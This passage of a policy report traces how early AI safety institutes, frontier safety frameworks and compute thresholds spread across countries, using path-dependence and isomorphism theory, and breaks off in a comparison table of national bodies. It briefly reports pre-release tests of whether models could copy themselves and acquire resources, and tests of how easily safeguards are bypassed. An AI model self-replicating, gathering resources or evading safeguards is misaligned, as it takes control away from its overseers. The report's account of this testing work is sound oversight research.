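# Path dependence in the spread of early AI oversight institutions across countries

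## What was copied, and what would it mean for a copy to become fixed?

The first institutions for overseeing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) took shape in 2023 and 2024, in a handful of governments and companies. Britain and the United States set up state bodies to test the most capable models. A few developers published policies on what they would do if their models became dangerous. Lawmakers began to write rules that apply once a developer uses more than a set amount of computing to train a model. Other countries, companies and legislatures soon adopted many of the same measures.

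Sociologists and political scientists have studied why institutions in different places come to look alike. Economic historians, and later political scientists, have studied path dependence, a process in which early and partly accidental choices shape later ones because each adoption makes the same choice more attractive. This process can end in lock-in, where a choice persists because it is hard to abandon, even after the original reasons for it have weakened. Copying and lock-in can each occur without the other. Governments may copy a design widely and later drop it without trouble, and a single country may keep a design for decades that no other country wanted.

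### Institutes, frameworks and evaluation regimes

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, describe a first wave of three, in Britain, the United States and Japan. They call the institute one of the first models of AI governance, perhaps the first, that different governments adopted in a similar form. All three bodies were technical, sat inside government, focused on the safety of advanced systems rather than AI in general, and had no regulatory powers. These traits are among the founding features, six design choices that the first institutes shared. But Britain gave its institute about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff. By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues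 counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something close to one, and these bodies were already becoming less alike. The European Union's AI Office, for example, tests models but also regulates the Union's whole AI market.

The second export, the frontier safety framework, came from companies. It is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. It covers frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Its main component is usually the capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards must apply. A company might decide, for instance, that a model able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon needs tighter security before release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies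 with such a framework in November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help with biological weapons. So companies have done at least some of what their frameworks promise.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, usually aimed at a named risk such as cyberattack or chemical and biological misuse. An evaluation regime determines who runs the tests, on which models, when, and with what consequences. Two common parts of these regimes are pre-deployment access and compute thresholds. Pre-deployment access lets outsiders test a developer's model before its public release. A compute threshold is a number of training operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs while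 training a model. Above that number, the model or its developer falls under a rule, so it is clear whom the regime covers before anyone runs a test.

Araujo and colleagues trace the institutes back to a British taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The main dates from then until December 2026 are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | The British government announces a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million |
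| September 2023 | The body becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce; the American developer Anthropic publishes an early frontier safety framework |
| October 2023 | A US executive order sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reporting to the government |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park; Britain announces its AI Safety Institute (the UK institute) and the United States its own (the US centre) |
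| February 2024 | Japan establishes an institute |
| May 2024 | Singapore gives an existing research centre the role of an institute; at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promise frameworks |
| August 2024 | The European Union's AI Act enters into force, with a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations |
| November 2024 | The Network, an international group of institutes, first meets, in San Francisco; its present name is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
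| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the executive order of October 2023 |
| February 2025 | The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The US centre becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| September 2025 | California enacts a law that obliges large frontier developers to publish frameworks |
| 2026 | The US centre changes its name again, to CAISSI; in December it and the UK institute are both still in being |

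### Why organisations grow alike

Isomorphism is the sociological term for the process by which organisations in one field become alike. DiMaggio and Powell's classic account, *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), argued that the state and the professions had replaced the competitive marketplace as the main driver of bureaucratic change. It also argued that, paradoxically, once a set of organisations has emerged as a field, rational people make their organisations more and more similar as they try to change them.

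"The Iron Cage Revisited" (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three mechanisms that make organisations alike, and the conditions under which to expect each. Coercive isomorphism comes from pressure by a body on which the organisation depends, such as a government or a funder. It should be strongest where a few bodies control the resources that everybody needs. Mimetic isomorphism is imitation under uncertainty. When goals are ambiguous and nobody knows which technique works, copying an organisation that looks successful is an easy and defensible way to decide. Normative isomorphism spreads through staff who trained in the same places and belong to the same professional circles, because they bring the same idea of a proper organisation to every employer. It should grow as the field professionalises and as people within it have more contact with one another.

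AI oversight in 2023 met the conditions for imitation fairly well. Governments disagreed about which risks mattered most, the science of testing models was young, and a new institute had very few working examples to look to. The conditions for the normative mechanism were met in part, since the people able to test a frontier model were few and often knew one another. Coercion is harder to see in the founding of the institutes, because no state could order another to build one. It is easier to imagine in the case of companies, which depend on governments for permission to sell. These are expectations drawn from theory, and they don't establish how the institutes actually spread. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, points out that DiMaggio and Powell never meant to claim that isomorphism matters more than divergence. Divergence therefore needs no special explanation, and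 a list of countries with similar bodies is not enough to identify which mechanism produced them.

Another reason for caution about lists is that an organisation's formal structure may not match what it does. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, sharply distinguished formal structure, meaning an organisation's offices, programmes and stated goals, from its day-to-day work. In their account, much formal structure comes from "myths", or shared beliefs about what a modern, responsible organisation ought to have. An organisation that adopts the expected structure gains legitimacy and resources whether or not the structure improves its work. But general rules fit particular cases badly, so the expected structure conflicts with the practical work. The organisation copes by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure while actual practice goes on separately.

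In Meyer and Rowan's examples, a bus company must run its required routes whether or not there are many passengers, and hospitals count treatments but try to ignore their cure rates. Inspection, where it happens at all, is ceremonial, because a serious inspection would expose the gap between formal structure and practice. This need not involve fraud, since staff may believe in the structure and work hard behind the scenes to make things work. As a result, organisations in one industry tend to resemble each other in formal structure while their practice varies a good deal.

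Decoupling is most likely where outsiders find the output hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan argue that efficiency often determines success when customers can inspect the product, but that survival depends more on conforming to what others expect when the technique is uncertain and the result is hard to appraise. Testing AI models for dangers that have mostly not yet occurred is closer to the second case. A government can therefore found an institute that has the right name and mission statement but tests very little, and a company can publish thresholds that never alter a release. A name can also change without the work changing. The British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, which alone is weak evidence that their work changed.

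### The channels along which policies travel

Political scientists study much the same phenomenon under the name "policy diffusion", in which one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it. The definition excludes cases where several governments face the same problem and independently reach the same answer. Scholars usually distinguish four channels of diffusion.

In learning, a government uses a policy's results elsewhere to update its view of what the policy would do at home. In emulation, the government looks at who has adopted the policy, rather than at its results, and aims to do what a respected or similar country does. In competition, the government adopts a policy because it would otherwise lose something when a rival adopts the policy, such as investment or influence over international standards. In coercion, a stronger state or an international body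 puts pressure on the government, through means ranging from trade sanctions to conditions on a loan.

Coercion corresponds closely to coercive isomorphism. Emulation corresponds to mimetic isomorphism, and overlaps with normative isomorphism where officials and experts share a professional view of what a serious country has. Learning fits less closely. It looks like imitation from outside, and lessons often spread through shared professional networks, but a government that learns can also conclude that the policy failed and decline to adopt it. Competition has no counterpart among the three mechanisms because DiMaggio and Powell were explaining similarity that market competition no longer drives.

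Of these distinctions, the one between learning and emulation matters most for lock-in, because a government that copied a policy for its results has a reason to drop it when the results disappoint, and a government that was merely emulating others lacks that reason. The timing of the early adoptions makes them look more like emulation. Japan established its institute in February 2024, three months after the UK institute was founded, which was too soon for anyone to know whether the British design reduced any risk. Japanese officials may still have learned practical things, such as how to recruit or how to approach a developer.

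### Path dependence, from typewriters to institutions

The best-known case of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) defines a path-dependent sequence as one in which much earlier events, including those dominated by chance, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. David's example begins in the late 1860s with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose writing machine jammed when neighbouring typebars struck in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams, and the arms maker Remington, which took over manufacture in 1873, finished the layout. The machine sold poorly, and at the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States.

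Engineers soon removed the original reason for the layout with new designs that avoided typebar clashes, and some makers offered a keyboard that put the ten most useful letters in one row. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard. Typists learned the layout that most machines had, and offices bought machines with that layout because more typists could use them.

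David identified three conditions that together produced the lock-in. The parts of the system had to fit one another (technical interrelatedness). The system became cheaper per user as it spread (economies of scale). Investment in it was hard to undo, because typists were expensive to retrain even though manufacturers could change keyboards cheaply. Railways show the same pattern on a larger scale. According to the economic-history encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, new railways nearly always took the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another.

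The economist W. Brian Arthur supplied the general theory. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a 1983 working paper that grew into a much-cited 1989 article, models people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In this model, small historical events do not always average out and can decide which technology takes the market. The winner need not be the best technology, and nobody can predict which it will be.

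Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, brought the theory into political science. He reserved "path dependence" for increasing returns, processes in which each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely, because switching to a once plausible alternative keeps getting harder. Many scholars had used the term to mean only that earlier events affect later ones, which is true of nearly everything. Pierson took four sources of increasing returns from Arthur, and each has a possible counterpart in AI oversight. The first is high set-up costs, such as an institute's first team of evaluators, because whoever has paid them wants to keep using what they bought. The second is learning by doing, since the skill people gain is often specific to one method. The third is coordination effects, which arise when a choice becomes more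 useful as others make it. For example, a test result becomes more useful once a foreign institute accepts it. The fourth is adaptive expectations, where a standard wins because everyone expects it to and prepares for it.

David (1994) later applied the idea to institutions in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, arguing that shared historical experience gives people mutually consistent expectations, which let them coordinate without a central director. He also compared an organisation's information channels and codes to durable capital assets. Forms, vocabulary and reporting lines built around one way of working are hard to adapt to another, much like a factory equipped to make only one product.

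### The urn

A simple game of chance called a Pólya urn shows how much early events can matter. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. In the comparison with institutions, the colours stand for two rival designs, and each draw stands for a new adopter choosing between them based on what others have done.

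If the urn holds r red and b blue balls, the next draw is red with probability r/(r+b), and the red share becomes (r+1)/(r+b+1). Otherwise the share becomes r/(r+b+1). The average of these two shares, weighted by their probabilities, is r/(r+b), the same as before the draw. This holds for every later draw too, so the expected long-run share of red always equals its present share. That share is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one red draw, when the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and 3/4 after two red draws.

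These figures are averages over many urns. Each urn settles at its own share of red, and from the starting position every share between zero and one is equally likely. After one red draw, red has a 3/4 chance of ending with the majority, and after two red draws it has a 7/8 chance. The colour of the first draw makes a difference of 1/3 to the expected long-run share of red (2/3 against 1/3), but once the urn holds 100 balls, the next draw makes a difference of only 1/101.

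In this urn the feedback is exactly proportional, so the normal result is a stable mixture. For one design to drive out the other, the feedback must be stronger than proportional, so that a colour with two thirds of the balls has more than a two-thirds chance of being drawn. One such rule sets the chance of red at r²/(r²+b²), where r and b are the numbers of red and blue balls. With two red balls and one blue, the chance of red is now 4/5 instead of 2/3, and the expected share of red after the next draw rises from 0.67 to 0.70. A lead therefore tends to keep growing. An even split lasts only until chance upsets it, and the share can settle only at all red or all blue. Starting from two red balls and one blue, the squared rule gives about a 54 per cent chance that blue is never drawn again, whereas under the proportional rule another blue draw is certain eventually. David cites a general theorem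 by Arthur and two colleagues that with unbounded increasing returns, the share of one colour converges to one with certainty, though nobody can predict which colour it will be.

If each newcomer copies an adopter at random, imitation produces roughly proportional feedback. Stronger feedback requires something more, such as a benefit from belonging to the majority. Whether AI oversight has produced such a benefit is an empirical question. The answer makes a large difference, because under imitation alone several designs should survive side by side.

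The urn model can also mislead. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, observes that the urn's future depends only on how many balls of each colour it holds, not on the order in which they arrived. Two reds and then a blue leave the same urn as a blue and then two reds. When historians say that sequence matters, they usually mean that the order matters too. Page also shows that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence, which constraints can also produce. In one example, taken from the political scientist Jacob Hacker, American wage controls during the Second World War stopped firms from raising pay but not from adding benefits. Firms competed for workers with health insurance, and a health system grew up around employers. A parliament with time for only one AI bill faces a similar constraint, since the design it picks shuts out the others even if that design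 never becomes more useful to anyone.

The urn model has two more limits when applied to countries. First, its mathematics describes very long runs of draws, whereas Araujo and colleagues had only seven jurisdictions to count. With so few adopters, an apparent winner may owe its lead to luck, and later choices could still reverse it. Second, balls never leave the urn, but governments can abolish institutions they have founded. The model describes how a design gets ahead, but it leaves out how hard it is to abandon one, which lock-in depends on.

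### How often is lock-in harmful?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have spent years disputing this whole line of argument, including the QWERTY example. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) separates three claims that often share one name. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm. A man who once parted his hair on the left, for example, may do so for life. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time, so it is an error only in hindsight. In third-degree path dependence, the serious kind, people fail to take a better option even though it is, or was, known and feasible and its benefits exceed the cost of obtaining it.

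They argue that only this remediable error conflicts with the view that rational people reach efficient outcomes, and that it should be rare because losses give people a motive to look for a way out. If a better technology exists, its owner can profit by lending it out, advertising it or paying the first users to switch. If switching would cost more than it gains, staying with the existing technology is the right decision, even if people regret the earlier choice. They add that writers on path dependence tend to collect evidence for the harmless kinds and then draw conclusions about the harmful one.

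That last complaint is fair, and it applies to AI oversight. Suppose governments in 2023 chose to test models without legal powers because they knew little and had to act fast. If the choice now looks poor, this may be only second-degree path dependence. To show that it is something worse, a critic has to name an alternative that was known and feasible then, or is now.

Pierson replies that the argument, whatever its merit for markets, applies poorly to politics. No one can patent a better public institution or raise venture capital to build it, and a poor institution seldom loses its customers to a rival. Politics has no measure of performance as clear as price, so mistakes are hard to notice and harder to trace to a cause, and people tend to filter out evidence that conflicts with what they already believe. Even when officials do learn, short terms of office discourage them from accepting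 losses now for later gains, and the rules of most political institutions favour the status quo. He adds that an error may be worth explaining even if no policymaker could have avoided it, because social scientists want to know why things turned out as they did.

Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims of inferior lock-in in private markets, but conceded that less is known outside markets. Pierson's argument shows that correction is weaker in politics than in markets, but not that any particular institution is a mistake. He also grants that models of competition can help explain elections and international relations, and AI oversight is exposed to both. A new government can reverse its predecessor's policy, and states watch what their rivals impose on their own developers. An office based on a minister's decision is also easier to undo than one based on a statute.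 Pierson's reply is therefore more persuasive for compute thresholds written into law than for an institute with no legal basis of its own.

### Four tests

To show that copying or lock-in mattered, we need evidence that other designs were feasible at the time. If only one design was possible, we don't need either to explain why it spread and lasted. The evidence should be an actual rival that somebody proposed or built, with the money and expertise to run it. The institutes had at least one possible rival, since the European Union had begun to design an institution for governing AI in 2021, and the resulting office has regulatory powers.

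Similarity between institutes is weak evidence that later adopters copied the first, because governments with the same problem and the same advisers may arrive at the same answer separately. Better evidence would be borrowed wording, staff who moved from one body to another, or officials who said which institute they had used as a model. Araujo and colleagues judge that the process leading up to the Bletchley summit heavily influenced all three first-wave institutes. But Britain and the United States announced theirs in the same month, so the order of events does not show who followed whom.

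Path dependence in Pierson's sense requires that each adoption make it harder for countries to abandon what they adopted. The number of adopters doesn't show whether this is happening. Even if twenty countries have the same kind of institute, any of them may be able to close its own as easily as if it were the only one. Adoption elsewhere makes closing harder only through connections between countries, such as a law that refers to another country's threshold, or test results that are valuable only while other institutes run the same tests.

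One test of whether a copied design has become fixed is whether it outlasts the reasons for choosing it. QWERTY passes, since the layout outlived the typebars that had called for it. Persistence alone is not enough, because a design may last simply because it still works. Applying the test means finding a moment when the original justification failed, through a change of government or technology, and seeing what people kept. The practice has to survive along with the name, or decoupling could be mistaken for lock-in. A design that governments took from Britain but could easily drop tomorrow would show only diffusion.

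## Why were the first institutes built to test models without legal powers?

### From taskforce to institute

The UK institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a different purpose. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, a UK Government press release of 24 April 2023, announced the taskforce. Ministers wanted it to give Britain its own capability in foundation models and to spread their use across the economy. Its £100 million was for foundation-model infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Safety mattered mostly because people would not adopt systems they did not trust. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the one that had procured Britain's Covid vaccines, and it reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The announcement gave it no powers over private companies, which it did not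 need to build and buy AI.

The taskforce's purpose changed over the summer, as Britain prepared to host the Bletchley summit. In June the government made Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, its chair, and on 7 September it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth's first progress report, the UK Government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), described "a start-up inside government" whose mission was to build a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. When Hogarth arrived, the host ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had only one frontier AI researcher among its roughly 1,500 civil servants, with three years' experience. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of such experience in total, and at the end of October Hogarth (2023) reported 150 years and 11 partner organisations. Total years of experience is a crude measure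 of a government's abilities, but the team had clearly grown fast.

On 2 November, the second day of the summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Under the UK Government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the research team and its evaluations moved into the new body. The rest of the taskforce's mission, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capability, stayed with policy teams in DSIT. The government also promised to extend funding beyond the initial £100 million by repeating the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, if the institute could show it still needed the money. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the annual budget at about £50 million, or $65 million.

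### A centre inside the standards agency

The American announcement came in the same week, just after President Biden signed the executive order on AI and while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was attending the summit with Vice President Kamala Harris. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) announced that the US centre would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency that develops measurement methods and mostly voluntary standards. The centre would help the department carry out its duties under the order. Congress provided the $10 million to set it up in the spending law for 2024, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*, but passed no statute defining the centre or its powers.

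Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, had been one of the main people at the White House behind the executive order. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, a July 2024 interview, she said NIST was chosen for its scientific base, which would let research, testing and guidance inform one another. NIST also had a precedent to build on in its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, published in January 2023.

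The 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make companies training models above a compute threshold tell the American government about them and about the results of their red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. This legal power belonged to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a different part of the Commerce Department from the institute that tested models. Kelly said that the two bodies worked closely together but that the bureau had not yet finished the reporting rules.

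### Six founding features

The British and American institutes both began as government bodies with technical staff. Their remit was limited to advanced AI, with an increasing focus on severe risks, and their main work was evaluating models. They had no regulatory power and relied on voluntary agreements for access to models.

The case for a government body was the most convincing. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered a week before the summit, Sunak (2023) argued that developers should not be "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Technology Secretary Donelan (2023) added that such tests need very sensitive knowledge and could expose private testers to legal trouble. For example, testing whether a model gives useful help with a nerve agent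 requires someone who knows which steps are hard. It also helped that British intelligence officials were involved from the start, with the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, on the taskforce's advisory board. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies also had more reason to open their models to a government, since it could threaten them with stronger measures if they refused.

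Both governments wanted technical staff because they had so few. Hogarth quoted the former Google chief Eric Schmidt as saying that nobody in government could get AI oversight right. He presented the hiring drive as an answer. The Prime Minister's backing and the approaching summit allowed Britain to recruit quickly, and it hired researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety non-profits. The pool was small enough for the two countries to draw on the same people. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, joined the British advisory board in September 2023 and became the US centre's head of AI safety the following April. DiMaggio and Powell expected this kind of professional overlap to make organisations alike. But Christiano joined the US centre after its founding, so his move is weak evidence about where the original design came from.

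Kelly justified the limited remit by pointing out that existing regulators already had authority over uses such as lending and hiring, whereas the frontier models underneath were new and changing quickly. In Britain, the limit resulted partly from how ministers had divided up the taskforce. The remit was also broader at first than later descriptions suggest. The founding paper listed four priorities for early evaluations: capabilities useful to criminals and attackers, the strength of safeguards, loss of human control, and effects on society such as discrimination, privacy harms and damage to democracy. By May 2024, on Araujo and colleagues' account, the institute's published tests had covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and the ease of bypassing safeguards, but not discrimination or privacy. The focus on severe risks therefore came partly from what the staff tested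 first, and the founders had not fixed it in advance.

Evaluations suited the UK institute's stated mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. They were also available, since a few companies and non-profits had begun to test models for dangerous abilities in late 2022 and early 2023. One of them, ARC Evals, which became a partner of the taskforce, had examined OpenAI and Anthropic systems before release to see whether they could copy themselves and acquire resources. The summit was only eight weeks away when Hogarth's first report appeared, and a small team could have tests ready to show there. The government acknowledged in the institute's founding paper that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's abilities and fail to prove that safeguards worked, so the institute would not declare any system safe.

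The founding paper stated that the institute "is not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Sunak gave two reasons for not rushing to regulate. He held a general presumption in favour of innovation, and he argued that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The CBI (2023), which represents British employers, welcomed the speech but also wanted support for immediate and effective governance. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), called Sunak's second reason "overly bleak" because it ignored years of research into how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks. In the United States, Kelly gave speed as the reason, since the centre had to keep up with a constantly changing technology.

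The British and American governments could also announce a testing body without legal powers in time for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, because it needed no new legislation. The British government had published a white paper on AI regulation in March 2023 but had no AI bill before Parliament. An American president can direct agencies by executive order but cannot create a new regulator with powers that Congress has not granted.

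The first institute relied on voluntary access because it lacked legal powers, but officials also presented this access as an achievement. The leading companies had promised the taskforce priority access to their systems, and Sunak cited this "privileged access" as a reason Britain was well placed to found the first institute. The founding paper was more cautious, stating that the institute's work would "depend on access" and only that the government would seek to have the companies extend their promise to the new body. Most of the leading developers were American, so a British law would have had to bind foreign companies, which could have responded by delaying their British releases. The US government had its own precedent for a voluntary approach in the safety commitments that leading companies made at the White House in July 2023.

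### How open was the choice?

Politicians and companies had discussed oversight bodies with legal powers throughout 2023. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw licences. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for licensing under an independent oversight body. OpenAI's leaders also proposed an international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful systems. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in June that he was open to the idea. The European Union was negotiating a law with a regulator to enforce it.

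None of these could have been running by November. Licensing requires officials who can judge applications, and in June DSIT had one person who knew the technology well. An international agency would have taken even longer. Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1953, and it was founded in 1957. In 2024 Kelly was unenthusiastic about heavy international structures, saying that the US centre had learned from the heads of existing organisations to keep its own network decentralised and nimble.

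The European Union showed that setting up a regulator with legal powers was feasible but slow. Lawmakers spent about three years on the AI Act, and the AI Office started work in 2024. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, found that more than 104 days after the Office's launch, it still had no chief scientist and no head for its AI safety unit. The British taskforce had published its first report and recruited several prominent researchers within 81 days of starting. The comparison slightly favours the British, because the taskforce only had to hire researchers, while the Office also had to prepare to enforce a law. Still, it supports the view that a government that wanted expertise quickly had good reason to postpone legal powers.

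A more modest option was a legal duty on developers to let the state test their most advanced models. Sunak's argument from ignorance has little force against it. A government that doesn't understand a technology has reason to avoid detailed rules about how to build it, but a duty to open models to testers would have helped the government understand them. The American reporting requirement shows that governments knew of this kind of measure and could use it. Britain would have needed an Act of Parliament, which the government could not have passed before the summit but could have promised there. Liebowitz and Margolis hold that a critic of lock-in has to name a known and feasible alternative, and this duty is a good candidate. It is harder to establish that it would have worked better. The companies were cooperating, at least in public, and an early attempt to compel them might have made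 them less willing to explain their systems or lend staff.

CFG probably offers the best defence of the original choice. When uncertainty is high, a government can first gather information and build expertise, then start steering the technology once it knows more. On this view, an institute without powers is the first stage of a longer plan. The defence works only if the government can move to the next stage, and the founding documents set no date or condition for doing so. The British paper said that research would "inform" regulation but did not specify which findings would lead to a law. In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, eight months after the institute's founding, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, so legislation was still a political option in Britain.

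### The access agreements of 2024

The voluntary arrangements had an uneven start. In April 2024 Politico reported that companies had failed to give the UK institute the access they had promised, a claim the institute denied. In June Anthropic let the institute test its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before release, and the US centre received the results. Some developers told CFG that they worked with the UK institute because it did the best work, not because it had been first, which shows that companies were choosing who tested their models.

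On 29 August 2024 the US centre made its own access to models more formal. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each set out a framework for the centre to receive major new models before and after their public release. The centre and the companies would also research together how to measure models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The centre planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

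Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) pointed out that the memorandums were not legally binding. Nothing in NIST's announcement let the centre delay a release or obliged a company to act on its suggestions. Only two developers had signed, although a month earlier Kelly had spoken of commitments from all the leading developers to work with the centre on testing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the deals came amid a growing push for regulation, including a controversial bill in California. That pressure may have encouraged the companies to sign, in which case voluntary access depended partly on the possibility of a law.

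Developers also wanted the US centre to last. On 21 October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those who signed a letter asking Congress to authorise it in statute by the end of the year. The centre had no power to compel the companies, and an industry letter in July had praised it as a place to develop voluntary standards. Congress did not act on the request that year, and the centre continued to depend on an executive order and annual funding.

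A CSIS report funded in part or whole by Microsoft compared the AI institutes with the American road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and gives them up to five stars. Manufacturers take part willingly and advertise good results. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the agency also sets binding standards and can order recalls, and the founders of the AI institutes had chosen not to combine testing with legal power in one body.

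### The first wave and its critics

The British, American and Japanese institutes, which Araujo and colleagues call the first wave, shared a basic design and all worked through research, standards and international cooperation. But the UK institute was directly inside DSIT, while the US centre was in a standards agency and the Japanese institute was in a technology promotion agency under the economy ministry. By October 2024, only the UK institute had published substantial evaluation work. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development and planned to use tests developed abroad.

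The "first wave" institutes therefore shared a form more than a practice. Their common lack of regulatory powers also partly reflects how the group was defined. The EU's AI Office started in the same period and tested models too, but Araujo and colleagues classed it as "distinct" because its mandate was broader and stronger. This excluded the one early body with regulatory powers. The study is good evidence that three governments chose a similar design, but much weaker evidence that early governments in general agreed on it. Araujo and colleagues do not try to explain why the institutes emerged.

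The same study collected three criticisms, one of which was that the institutes were too narrow. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that developers can game the tests, that the tests neglect bias and fairness, and that examining a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a hospital or a school. Other critics, especially in the United States, feared that the focus on safety would harm innovation. Araujo and colleagues replied that a specialised body can keep up with a fast-moving field, and that an institute could publish its order of priorities to show which problems it would tackle next. Publishing priorities would make the omissions easier to see, but it would not answer the objection to testing in isolation, which concerns the method itself.

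Duplication was another worry. International standards bodies already existed, the United Nations represented many more countries than the rich ones that had founded institutes, and several institutes were running similar general tests. CSIS found that most members of the Network planned to perform the same seven functions, though it saw this as a good basis for cooperation. Araujo and colleagues answered that older organisations are often slow, that institutes could specialise, and that some overlap is useful because one body may catch what another misses. The argument for overlap is persuasive for tests of dangerous capabilities, since a second team may find an ability that the first failed to draw out. It is less persuasive for standards, because two competing versions can be worse than one.

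The last criticism was that the institutes were too close to the companies they tested. Officials who depend on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to embarrass it, and a voluntary arrangement that works can reduce support for a law. Araujo and colleagues recommended that institutes be transparent and leave regulation to other agencies, which could use their technical advice. Both remedies had limits in Britain. According to techUK (2024), a trade association for technology companies, the UK institute kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and published only selected results. Britain had regulators for data protection, competition and medicines, but none was specifically responsible for frontier models. If the institute found a dangerous ability in a new model, no other agency had a clear power to stop the release.

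## Which countries followed, and what did they keep or change?

Ten comparable bodies followed the British and American institutes between February 2024 and August 2026. Only one of them, the European Union's AI Office, can compel developers to act. The other nine test or study AI models without legal powers of their own, as the first institutes did.

Sources disagree on which countries have an institute. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, lists nine countries, including China but not India or Kenya. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) includes India and Kenya but not China. The lists differ because there is no agreed definition of an institute. China's body is an association of existing research organisations, and India's is spread across universities.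 Kenya belongs to the Network, although CSIS found in late 2024 that its government had not clearly said whether it would set up an institute.

The table scores the ten bodies on the six founding features. It omits Kenya, which has no confirmed institute. In the column for government bodies, "partly" means that the body is a state-funded research organisation or a mixed group. The scores describe each body's stated design, which may differ from how it works in practice.

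| Body | Year | Host | Budget | Government body | Technical staff | Only advanced AI | Mainly evaluations | No regulatory power | Voluntary access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | About US$37m (2022 set-up) | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
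| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | €46.5m (set-up) | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Canada | 2024 | Federal innovation department | C$50m over five years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, with universities | Unclear | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
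| France | 2025 | Four existing bodies, under two state directorates | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | 2025 | Association of research organisations | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
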